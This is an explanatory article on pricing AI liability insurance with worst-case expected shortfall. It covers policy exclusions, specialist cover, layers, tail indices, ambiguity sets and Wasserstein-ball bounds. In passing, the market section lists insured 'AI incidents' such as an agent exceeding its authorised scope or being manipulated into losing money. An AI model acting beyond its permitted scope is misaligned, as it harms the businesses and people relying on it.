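# Worst-case expected shortfall in pricing AI liability insurance

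## How AI-caused losses are insured and priced

AI liability insurance covers the compensation a business owes when its AI system harms someone. For example, a chatbot might misinform a customer, or a hiring tool might reject applicants unlawfully. The insurer collects a premium in advance and must also hold capital, which is its own money set aside to cover years when claims are far above average. Both amounts depend on how likely very large claims are, which no one can yet estimate with confidence because AI has produced too few claims.

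Worst-case expected shortfall is a proposed tool for pricing AI liability insurance when the insurer does not know which distribution of losses it faces. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst few per cent of years. The insurer can calculate it under every distribution it is unwilling to rule out and base its price on the highest result. Whether that result is usable depends on which distributions the insurer includes, and above all on how common extreme losses are under them.

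### Developers, deployers and injured parties

A typical AI claim involves a developer that builds the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a deployer that uses it in its business, such as an airline with a customer-service chatbot, and a third party that is harmed. Liability insurance covers what a developer or deployer owes to third parties, while first-party insurance reimburses a business for its own costs.

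Many AI policies combine first-party cover, for the policyholder's own losses, with liability cover, for claims by others. The insurer Cowbell will sell one from 1 January 2027 to US businesses that use AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making payments without a person approving each one. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy pays after an "AI Incident", for example when a tool exceeds its authorised scope or produces unsafe output. The first-party cover includes money lost through a manipulated agent and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. The liability cover can include legal defence and damages when someone alleges discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury or property damage.

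Contracts move much of the liability from developers to deployers. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. So a deployer that spends $100,000 a year on a model and then loses a $5 million injury suit over what the model did can recover at most $100,000 from the developer. Intellectual-property claims are an exception, because the big developers indemnify their customers against them. The cap applies only to the customer who agreed to it, so people outside the contract can still sue the developer directly, as authors and newspapers have done over copyright.

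Buyers of AI liability insurance include many deployers, whose exposures are mostly of ordinary commercial size, and a few frontier developers, whose exposures run into the billions. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and notes that Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

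Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, the insurer may still have to pay for an AI loss, which insurers call "silent" cover. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI losses that fall under policies whose drafters did not clearly consider AI, either as a cause of loss or as something to exclude.

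Which policy pays depends mostly on how the claimant frames the complaint. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, gives several examples. A claim about defective software points to a technology errors-and-omissions policy, while a claim about a biased hiring tool points to employment-practices cover, even if both involve the same model. The insurer AXA XL has published four AI loss scenarios, including a deepfake payment fraud and an outage at a major AI provider. Each scenario engages different policies, though Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL did not say which.

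Losses caused by AI seem to lead to familiar kinds of claims, so one can argue that they do not call for a new kind of insurance. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from Chubb, one of the largest insurers, treats AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils", so a chatbot's leak of personal data is still a privacy incident. This does not help much with pricing, because the premiums on older policies include little or nothing for AI. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as finding that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

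Many insurers have responded by preparing to take AI out. The main vehicle is a set of standard clauses for commercial general liability insurance, the broad policy that US businesses buy against injury and damage claims. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most such policies build on, and in January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own account of them:

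| Form | Part of the policy it changes | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, both main coverages | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

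"Personal and advertising injury" includes wrongs such as defamation, an obvious risk for a system that writes text. The definition of generative AI is wide, covering any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The phrase "arising out of" may widen the exclusion further, and Leung and colleagues warn that in practice it could reach well beyond the few threats the wording names. Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a claimant asserts that AI played a part.

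It is unclear how many policies now carry these exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites reporting that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force. But a filing only permits an insurer to use a clause, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports that they found no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions, and that they judged the largest group of insurers to be still silent on AI. They reached that judgement by elimination, so it is less certain than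 a count.

Some people in the insurance trade object to the exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn their living by placing cover, so they have a reason to oppose exclusions. The limited claim activity Doyle describes means that insurers are deciding what to exclude mostly on judgement.

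### Specialist policies and their limits

The market for explicit AI cover is small, and Leung and colleagues find that managing general agents dominate it. These firms design and sell policies, while insurers, often syndicates at Lloyd's of London, carry the risk.

These policies have modest limits. Testudo, which covers third-party claims over AI-generated output, offers up to $9.25 million per insured, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation in January. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Reinsurance News describes one arrangement that gives a business an AI limit of $25 million or more and a separate $10 million limit for cyber losses, so that AI losses cannot use up the cyber cover.

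Some of the products are narrow as well as small. Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, pays when a model's measured performance drops below a target the insurer and customer agreed beforehand. That risk is much easier to assess than open-ended liability. AXA XL's generative-AI clause covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but excludes those that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which make up most of the potential market.

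These limits look very small next to a frontier developer's exposures. Anthropic's copyright settlement equals the full limits of thirty AIUC policies combined. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Insurers hesitate to offer higher limits partly because a single faulty model could produce claims on thousands of policies at once, a risk called accumulation, and partly because they do not know what to charge.

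### What a premium contains

A premium has to cover an expected loss, expenses and a capital loading. The expected loss is the average amount the insurer would pay if it could repeat the same year many times. Expenses are the costs of selling the policy, assessing the customer and handling claims. The capital loading is the return investors want for backing the policy with money they could invest elsewhere and could lose in a bad year.

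Suppose an insurer expects to pay $60,000 a year in claims on a policy, spends $25,000 a year running it, and holds $1 million of capital against it, on which investors want a 10 per cent annual return. Ignoring what the insurer earns by investing the premium, the price is $60,000 + $25,000 + $100,000, or $185,000. The $100,000 return on capital, called the capital loading, is the largest part. This is common where claims are rare and severe, because the insurer pays nothing in most years and a great deal in a few. A mistake about the bad years therefore distorts both the expected loss and the capital loading.

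Insurers seldom promise to pay a whole loss. A policy starts to pay at its *attachment point* and stops once it has paid its *limit*, and the band of loss in between is a *layer*. With attachment point a, limit ℓ and loss X, the payment is

min( max(X − a, 0), ℓ ).

Large businesses stack several layers of insurance, often from different insurers. Suppose a deployer has an ordinary specialist policy with a $25 million limit and a second policy that attaches at $25 million and has the same limit. If the deployer owes $20 million, the second policy pays nothing. If it owes $40 million, the first pays $25 million and the second pays $15 million. If it owes $200 million, each policy pays its full $25 million and the deployer must pay the remaining $150 million.

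Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called *reinsurance*. A reinsurer may cover a fixed share of every claim or a layer of the insurer's total losses for the year. Either arrangement lets the insurer offer higher limits than its own capital would support. When reinsurers decline a risk, primary insurers tend to cut their limits or leave the market. For a few perils, such as nuclear accidents and terrorism, governments have ended up backing the top layers of coverage.

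### Tails and the tail index

To find the expected loss on a layer, an insurer needs a *loss distribution*, which gives the probability that a year's loss will exceed any given amount. A *quantile* is the amount that the loss has a given probability of not exceeding. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a year's loss exceeds $5 million, then $5 million is the 99 per cent quantile, or loosely the once-in-a-century loss. The *tail* is the part of the distribution beyond some high amount, and only losses in the tail reach a layer with a high attachment point.

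For some quantities the tail dies away very fast. Plenty of adults are 1.8 metres tall and none are 3.6. Insurance losses of the worst sort often behave differently, and actuaries commonly describe them with a power law:

P(X > x) = C × x^(−γ) for large x.

Here C is a constant that sets the overall level, and γ is the *tail index*. A loss ten times larger is 10^γ times less likely, so a $100 million loss is a hundred times rarer than a $10 million loss if γ = 2, but only ten times rarer if γ = 1. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and when γ is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. No premium would then be enough for a policy without a limit. A layer's expected payment is still finite because the limit caps it, but it depends heavily on γ.

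To see how heavily, suppose everyone agrees that the deployer above has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing more than $1 million, and that the power law holds above that amount. The second policy covers the part of a loss between $25 million and $50 million. Its expected payment is the sum, over every dollar in that layer, of the probability that the loss reaches that dollar. In millions of dollars, and for γ other than 1, this is 0.05 × (50^(1−γ) − 25^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ).

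| Tail index γ | How much rarer a tenfold loss is | Chance per year of a loss above $25 million | Expected yearly payment on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 1 in 12,500 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 1 in 2,500 | $5,900 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 in 500 | $34,700 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 1 in 190 | $101,000 |

The expected payment rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, before the insurer adds anything for capital. But the distribution of losses up to $1 million is the same in all four rows, so in nineteen years out of twenty this deployer's own record would give the insurer no way to choose among them.

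Publicly recorded AI losses also do not show how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. CSIS attributes four to AI systems generating false content: CAD 812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, $110 million for Google and $1.5 billion for Anthropic. These amounts are not comparable. Arup lost its money to fraudsters who used a deepfake, the Google figure is a claimant's demand, and Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright in the books it used for training, which has little to do with false content. The list also has only four amounts and does not record how many deployments produced no loss.

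The insurer must still quote a price for a layer and decide how much capital to hold against it, even though nobody knows γ.

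## Expected shortfall and its worst case

Insurers and regulators mostly use one of two measures of a bad year. Both start from a tail level β, the share of worst years under consideration, such as 0.01 for the worst year in a hundred. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that a year's loss exceeds with probability at most β. *Expected shortfall* (ES), which many papers call conditional value at risk or tail value at risk, is the average loss over the worst share β of years. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast this average with VaR, which they describe as the minimum loss in the same worst cases.

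Suppose an insurer simulates 1,000 equally likely years, and the eleven largest losses, in millions of dollars, are 80, 35, 22, 15, 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5. At β = 0.01, the worst share is the ten years with the largest losses. VaR is the smallest of those ten losses, $5 million, and expected shortfall is their average, $20 million. If the largest loss were $160 million, VaR would still be $5 million, but expected shortfall would rise to $28 million.

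The gap between VaR and expected shortfall is wider for a policy that seldom pays. The deployer's second policy, for example, covers the part of a loss between $25 million and $50 million. Even with a tail index of 0.7, a loss reaches that layer only about once in 190 years, so the VaR of the policy's payment at β = 0.01 is zero. Expected shortfall is positive. Every payment falls in the worst 1 per cent of years, so expected shortfall equals the expected yearly payment divided by 0.01.

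| Tail index γ | VaR of the payment | Expected shortfall of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | 0 | $590,000 |
| 1 | 0 | $3.5 million |
| 0.7 | 0 | $10.1 million |

Acerbi and Tasche define expected shortfall as the average loss over exactly the worst share β of years, counting only as many tied years as are needed to fill that share. The treatment of ties matters for insurance because many payments are tied at zero or at the policy limit. The common shorthand, the average of all losses at or above VaR, fails here because, with a VaR of zero, it averages over every year, including those with no payment, and gives only the ordinary expected payment.

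### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a single minimisation gives both measures. With X for the year's loss and E for the probability-weighted average over all years,

ES = min over u of { u + E[max(X − u, 0)] / β }.

(Their own β is the confidence level, 1 minus the tail level.) The expectation in the formula is the expected payment on an unlimited policy with attachment point u. Raising u by a dollar adds a dollar to the first term and subtracts P(X > u)/β dollars from the second. This lowers the total while P(X > u) exceeds β, so the minimum is at VaR, where the two are equal. The second term is then the average excess over VaR in the worst years, and adding VaR back gives expected shortfall.

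In the simulated years, u = 5 leaves a total excess of 150 over 1,000 years, or 0.15 a year. Dividing by 0.01 gives 15, and adding 5 gives 20, the same answer as before. With u = 10, the result is 21.4. The expression is convex in u, so its graph has a single valley and a simple search cannot stop at a false minimum.

### Why expected shortfall suits large losses

The first reason, shown in the examples, is that VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. The second is that VaR for a whole portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs for its parts, which means VaR is not *subadditive*.

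Suppose two independent policies each have a 0.8 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim and otherwise pay nothing. At β = 0.01, each has a VaR of zero, but the chance of at least one claim is about 1.6 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is $10 million. An insurer that used VaR to set capital policy by policy would hold no capital for them. Expected shortfall is $8 million for each policy and about $10.1 million for the pair, so adding the separate figures gives a conservative total of $16 million. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives a similar example with two bonds, which each have a VaR of 8.9 but a combined VaR of 27.8.

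Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that expected shortfall is subadditive. In outline, each policy's average loss over the combined portfolio's ten worst years is no more than its average over its own ten worst years. The portfolio's average loss over its ten worst years therefore cannot exceed the sum of the policies' separate averages.

Bank regulators have switched from VaR to expected shortfall. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, says in *The market risk framework* (2019) that expected shortfall makes up for VaR's shortcomings in capturing extreme losses. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, requires banks to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, or β = 0.025. Insurance regulators are divided. Swiss rules use expected shortfall at β = 0.01, while the European Union's Solvency II uses VaR at β = 0.005, according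 to Milliman's *How equivalent are the quantitative aspects of Swiss Solvency Test*. The new global standard for large international insurers also uses VaR at β = 0.005, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025). An insurer may therefore calculate VaR for its regulator and expected shortfall for its own pricing.

### A power-law example

The simplest power law shows how strongly expected shortfall depends on the tail. Let P(X > x) = x^(−γ) for losses of 1 or more, in millions of dollars. Setting x^(−γ) equal to β gives

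VaR = β^(−1/γ).

Expected shortfall is the average of VaR over all tail levels between 0 and β. For γ greater than 1, integrating gives

ES = γ/(γ − 1) × β^(−1/γ).

At β = 0.01 the results are:

| Tail index γ | VaR ($ million) | Expected shortfall ($ million) | ES ÷ VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 65 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite | – |

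As γ falls from 1.5 to 1.1, VaR triples while expected shortfall grows elevenfold. When γ is 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite, because the average loss over all years is infinite and the average over the worst years cannot be smaller. VaR remains finite even then, so an insurer relying on it could wrongly think it had measured the risk.

The same sensitivity makes expected shortfall hard to estimate from data. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) derive an error bound that requires the average of X^(1+λ) to be finite for some λ above zero. With n independent observations, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)). If the variance is finite, λ can be 1, and four times as much data halves the bound. For a power law with γ = 1.1, λ must be below 0.1, and halving the bound takes more than 2,000 times as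 much data. Mulumudi and colleagues also show that, when tails are heavy, a single observation can reverse a choice between options based on their estimated expected shortfall. The probability of this is small, but careful estimation cannot eliminate it.

### Risk and ambiguity

All these calculations start from a known distribution. Someone betting on a fair roulette wheel faces only *risk*, because the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. *Ambiguity* means that the odds are also unknown. *Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (Su, Hu and Zou, 2025) uses "distributional ambiguity" for the case where a practitioner knows the distribution of losses only partly or not at all. An insurer of AI liability is in that position because its data fit many tail indices equally well.

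The insurer may still have a *nominal model*, the single distribution it would use if it had to pick one. It can then write down an *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions that it is not willing to rule out. *Worst-case expected shortfall* is the highest expected shortfall among them:

worst-case ES = max over P in the ambiguity set of ES(P).

(Strictly this is a supremum, since the set may contain distributions that approach the highest value without any reaching it.)

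The four tail indices in the table for the deployer's second policy form a small ambiguity set, with a worst-case expected shortfall of $10.1 million. An insurer willing to give each a probability of one quarter would face ordinary risk instead, and would calculate an expected shortfall of about $3.6 million. The worst case is useful when nobody can defend such probabilities, because it doesn't require them. Its drawback is that it depends only on the most extreme member of the set. Adding a fifth distribution, with γ = 0.5, would roughly double the worst case to $20.7 million on a layer that can pay at most $25 million, even if the insurer strongly doubted that the distribution belonged in the set.

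### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

Useful ambiguity sets usually contain infinitely many distributions, so the insurer cannot work through them one by one. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula provides a way round this. Substituting it into the definition gives a maximum over distributions of a minimum over u, and under suitable conditions the two can change places:

worst-case ES = min over u of { u + (1/β) × max over P of E[max(X − u, 0)] }.

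The inner problem is now to find the highest expected payment on an unlimited policy with attachment point u. An expected payment is an ordinary average, which is much easier to maximise than an average over a tail whose starting point depends on the distribution. For many sets of distributions, the maximum has a known formula or can be found by a standard optimisation. The remaining step is a search over the single number u.

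The exchange works because the expression in braces is convex in u and linear in the probabilities. The ambiguity set must also be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) uses the exchange for Wasserstein balls and φ-divergence balls, two common convex sets of distributions close to a nominal model.

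A short list of models is not convex, and the difference can be large. Suppose that under one model the loss is $5 million every year, and under another it is $100 million once in 2,000 years and otherwise nothing. At β = 0.01 each has an expected shortfall of $5 million. But if an insurer gives the second model a 99 per cent chance of being right, the mixture has an expected shortfall of $9.7 million, because the worst 1 per cent of years includes both the $100 million losses and some of the $5 million losses. The exchanged formula returns this higher figure even if the insurer listed only the two original models. It can never be too low, because fixing u before knowing the distribution cannot give a lower result than choosing u afterwards. If the insurer does not know which model is right, it should arguably prefer the higher figure.

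### The bound from a mean and a standard deviation

The simplest ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its worst-case expected shortfall is

μ + σ × √((1 − β)/β).

The proof is short. Divide the years into the worst share β, whose average loss is ES, and the rest. Let d be the difference between ES and μ. Since all years together average μ, the rest must average βd/(1 − β) less than μ. The variance σ² is at least the part that comes from the gap between the two groups:

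β × d² + (1 − β) × (βd/(1 − β))² = d² × β/(1 − β).

So d² × β/(1 − β) is at most σ², and d is at most σ × √((1 − β)/β). d reaches this maximum only when losses do not vary within either group. The worst-case distribution therefore has two possible losses, μ + σ√((1 − β)/β) with probability β and μ − σ√(β/(1 − β)) otherwise.

The exchanged formula gives the same bound. For a given u, the highest expected excess is half of √(σ² + (u − μ)²) − (u − μ), and minimising the formula over u produces the bound. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, uses an exchange of this kind to prove a more general result for any measure that averages VaR across tail levels and gives larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones. The worst case for each such measure is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

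At β = 0.01 the multiple for expected shortfall is 9.95, against about 2.7 for a normal distribution. With a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, the worst case is $30.8 million. The distribution that attains it has a loss of $30.8 million in one year out of a hundred and about $0.7 million in all the others. VaR has the same worst-case value, because the worst 1% of years in that distribution all have the same loss. The VaR bound also follows from Cantelli's inequality, which *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) states as an upper limit on the probability of a loss of x or more: σ²/(σ² + (x − μ)²), for x above the mean. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the bound.

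A portfolio with only two possible annual losses is implausible. Su and colleagues report that a major criticism of sets defined only by moments (averages of powers of the loss, such as the mean and variance) is that their worst case is always a few isolated points, whatever the true distribution. The worst-case distribution also changes with β. At β = 0.001, the worst case with the same mean and standard deviation has a loss of $95.8 million once in a thousand years, so no single distribution is the worst at both levels of β.

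For AI liability, the larger difficulty is that σ may be infinite. In the power-law example with γ = 3, the bound is $10.1 million against a true expected shortfall of $7.0 million, which is cautious but usable. When γ is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and so is the bound, even though the true expected shortfall at γ = 1.5 is only $65 million. A sample of losses always has a finite standard deviation, so an insurer could use that in the formula without noticing that the true one is infinite. It would then have assumed away the heavier tails that were its reason for wanting a worst case.

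### Why the tail needs a constraint

An insurer might try to avoid assumptions about the tail by fitting a model to ordinary losses and allowing for a small error ε in the probabilities. If it doesn't restrict where the error can fall, its ambiguity set includes every distribution made by moving probability ε from the nominal model to a single loss M, however large.

If ε is smaller than β and M is very large, the loss M takes up a fraction ε/β of the worst years. As losses cannot be negative, expected shortfall is at least

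(ε/β) × M.

With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001 (once in 10,000 years), expected shortfall is at least M/100. That is $10 million for a loss of $1 billion and $10 billion for a loss of $1 trillion. The set places no upper limit on M, so worst-case expected shortfall is infinite for any ε above zero.

Loss data cannot establish that the annual probability of a catastrophic loss is zero. After ten years without one, a probability as high as 26 per cent is consistent with the record at the 95 per cent confidence level. After ten thousand such years, the upper limit would be about 0.03 per cent. The insurer has to get a limit on the tail from another source, such as physical limits on damage, the terms of the policy, experience with other perils or expert judgement.

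VaR does not have this problem as long as ε is smaller than β, because moving so little probability shifts the quantile by a limited amount. VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile, which makes it robust but also uninformative about catastrophes. The insurer has to pay those losses whether or not its measure includes them, though someone who prefers VaR could fairly object that expected shortfall makes the answer depend on the part of the distribution that nobody can observe.

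### The possible constraints

As Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, note, whether the worst case is finite depends on the restrictions that define the set. The main candidates are these:

| Constraint | What the insurer must be willing to assume | What it does to worst-case expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | No year costs more than M | Keeps it at or below M |
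| Moment | The mean, the variance or the average of some other power of the loss | Often makes it finite, but with an implausible worst distribution |
| Distance | The truth lies within a radius δ of the nominal model | Depends on how the distance treats extreme losses |
| Shape | For example, larger losses are always less likely than smaller ones | Rules out isolated spikes, but needs another constraint to give a finite value |
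| Tail index | γ is at least some value above 1 | Makes it finite if the insurer also limits how common large losses are |

A maximum loss is the easiest to defend, because a policy limit sets one. The payment on the deployer's second policy cannot exceed $25 million, however heavy the tail of the underlying loss. But if the insurer allows a 1 per cent chance of a full-limit payment, worst-case expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is the full $25 million, which the policy already states. The calculation is informative only when ε is well below β. At ε = 0.001, moving probability to the limit can add at most $2.5 million to the nominal figure. Under Basel's rules, a bank must use the maximum possible loss as a last resort if it cannot produce an acceptable stress scenario for a risk that it cannot model.

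If losses cannot be negative, the mean alone gives a finite bound on expected shortfall. The worst share β of years cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so expected shortfall is at most μ/β. An expected loss of $60,000 a year therefore limits it to $6 million at β = 0.01. Gao and colleagues treat the cases between this bound and the variance bound, with a known mean and a limit on the average of |X − μ|^κ for any κ above 1. Taking κ below 1.5 allows tails with γ = 1.5, which a variance constraint excludes. Lowering κ also raises the multiple in the bound, which at β = 0.01 is about 10 for κ = 2 and about 32 for κ = 1.25. The insurer still needs an estimate of μ for all of these bounds, and when the tail is heavy, a few losses it has not yet seen can make up most of the mean.

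Gao and colleagues also consider a cap on expected shortfall itself, which an expert or a regulator might set as the most severe credible tail. The cap can be useful when the insurer wants the worst case of some other measure. If the insurer wants the worst case of expected shortfall at the same β, and the set's other constraints allow values that high, the result is the cap itself.

Distance constraints require the least knowledge of extreme losses, since the insurer needs only a nominal model and a radius. But Deo notes that some φ-divergence balls contain distributions with an infinite mean, and for those sets worst-case expected shortfall is infinite whatever nominal model the insurer chose.

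## Sets of distributions close to a fitted model

The set of all distributions within a radius δ of the nominal model is a *ball*, and its contents depend on how the insurer measures distance. A Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A φ-divergence measures how strongly the nominal probabilities must be reweighted to produce the other distribution. With a small radius, both measures keep the distribution of ordinary losses close to the nominal one, but they allow very different tails.

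### Wasserstein balls

To compare two lists of equally likely years, sort each list by loss, pair the largest loss with the largest, the second with the second and so on, and note the gap in each pair. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

W = (average of |gap|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average gap, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large moves. Both are amounts of money. If each of the ten largest losses in the previous section's 1,000 simulated years increases by $10 million, the average gap is $0.1 million and the root-mean-square gap is $1 million, while expected shortfall at β = 0.01 rises from $20 million to $30 million.

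A uniform shift of this kind is the worst that a Wasserstein ball allows. For a radius δ,

worst-case ES = nominal ES + δ/β^(1/p).

Raising losses in the worst share β of years by an amount c produces a distance of β^(1/p) × c, so a radius of δ permits c = δ/β^(1/p). No other change within that radius raises expected shortfall more, because the rise is at most the average gap over the worst share β of years. That average is at most the p-th root of the average of |gap|^p over the same years, which is at most (δ^p/β)^(1/p) = δ/β^(1/p). The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the formula using the same shift, and Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) obtain it in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* as one case of a result for a much wider class of risk measures.

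Suppose losses are in millions of dollars, the radius is δ = 0.1 ($100,000), and β = 0.01. The amount added to the nominal expected shortfall is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for p = 1 and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for p = 2. If the nominal model is the power law P(X > x) = x^(−γ) with γ = 3, its expected shortfall of $7.0 million rises to $17.0 million for p = 1 and $8.0 million for p = 2.

These answers differ because each order measures a small chance of a huge loss differently. Suppose the insurer moves a probability of 1 in 10,000 to losses $1 billion higher. With p = 1, this uses up the whole radius, since 0.0001 × $1,000 million = $0.1 million, and it can add the same $10 million to expected shortfall as the uniform shift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a sequence of such distributions, each moving a smaller probability further than the last. With p = 2, the radius allows a move of $1 billion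 only for a probability of 1 in 100 million, which adds about $1,000 to expected shortfall.

A ball of order 1 caps the product of the probability moved and the distance it moves, which the unrestricted error ε of the previous section did not. Worst-case expected shortfall therefore stays finite as long as the nominal mean is finite.

The order p also determines which tail indices distributions in the ball can have. A power law with an index below p has an infinite average of X^p, so it is infinitely far from any nominal model for which that average is finite. A power law with an index above p is a finite distance away, so mixing it into the nominal model with a small enough weight gives a distribution within any given radius. The mixture's tail has the smaller of the two indices. A ball of order 1 therefore contains distributions with tail indices down to 1, but a ball of order 2 contains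 none with an index below 2, however large its radius.

Using VaR instead of expected shortfall does not help much here. VaR barely changes when a tiny probability moves very far, but it does change when the whole worst share of years moves a moderate distance. According to a formula that Liu and colleagues quote, the worst case for VaR comes from raising the smallest losses in the worst share to a common level, as high as the radius allows. In the example with p = 1, this raises VaR from $4.6 million to $16.8 million, almost as high as worst-case expected shortfall.

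### How the addition grows as β falls

The addition δ/β^(1/p) does not depend on the nominal model. The table compares it with the nominal expected shortfall of the power law and of an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, whose tail is much lighter. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and δ is 0.1.

| Tail level β | Nominal ES, power law with γ = 3 | Nominal ES, exponential | Addition, p = 1 | Addition, p = 2 |
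|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 1,000 | 10 |

Each tenfold cut in β multiplies the power law's expected shortfall by 10^(1/γ), which is 2.15 when γ = 3, and the addition by 10^(1/p). Deo proves that for a power-law nominal model with γ above p, the logarithm of worst-case expected shortfall divided by the logarithm of nominal expected shortfall approaches γ/p as β goes to zero. With γ = 3 and p = 1, the worst case eventually grows like the cube of the nominal figure. For light tails such as the exponential or the normal, the ratio of logarithms grows without bound, because the nominal figure grows more slowly than any power of 1/β.

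In one of Deo's illustrations, with p = 1, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the shift is 100 for any nominal model. It raises expected shortfall from about 42 to 142 for a heavy-tailed model and from about 4 to 104 for a light-tailed one. Allowing for error in the fitted model therefore raises expected shortfall by a larger proportion when the insurer has fitted a lighter tail.

These are limits, and an insurer working at β = 0.01 may be far from them. For the power law with p = 2, the addition exceeds the nominal figure only when β falls below about 1 in 11 million. With p = 1, this happens below about 1 in 58, well within the range regulators use.

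The insurer could shrink δ as β falls, to keep the addition in proportion, but Deo points out that this requires tuning the radius to the tail. With p = 1 and γ = 3, δ would have to fall in proportion to β^(2/3). The exponent depends on γ, which the insurer does not know.

A radius that looks cautious can also be too small to include a plausible alternative. Suppose the fitted index is 3 but the true one is 1.5. The true expected shortfall at β = 0.01 is then $65 million, far above the worst case of $17 million. The distance of order 1 between the two power laws is the difference between their means, $1.5 million, so the insurer would need a radius fifteen times as large to include the true distribution. Worst-case expected shortfall would then be $157 million, more than twice the true value. With p = 2 the distance is infinite, so no finite radius would be enough.

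### The worst distribution and the worst tail

Deo also shows that, for p above 1 and a continuous nominal model, the shifted distribution is the only worst case, and that it keeps the nominal tail index. This seems to conflict with an earlier result by Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, on the highest probability that any distribution in the ball gives to a loss above x. In their Wasserstein distance, moving a unit of probability from y to x adds |x^s − y^s|, so their s corresponds to p. For any nominal tail index above s, the highest probability is about δ × x^(−s) when x is large, because moving a probability q from ordinary losses up to x adds about q × x^s to the distance.

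Both results are right. Birghila and colleagues solve a separate problem for each x, and each has a different worst-case distribution. The curve through these maxima has a tail index of s, but no single distribution in the ball follows the whole curve, because a distribution that did would be infinitely far from the nominal model. Deo's worst-case distributions also change with β, as do those for a known mean and standard deviation, but each of Deo's keeps the nominal tail index.

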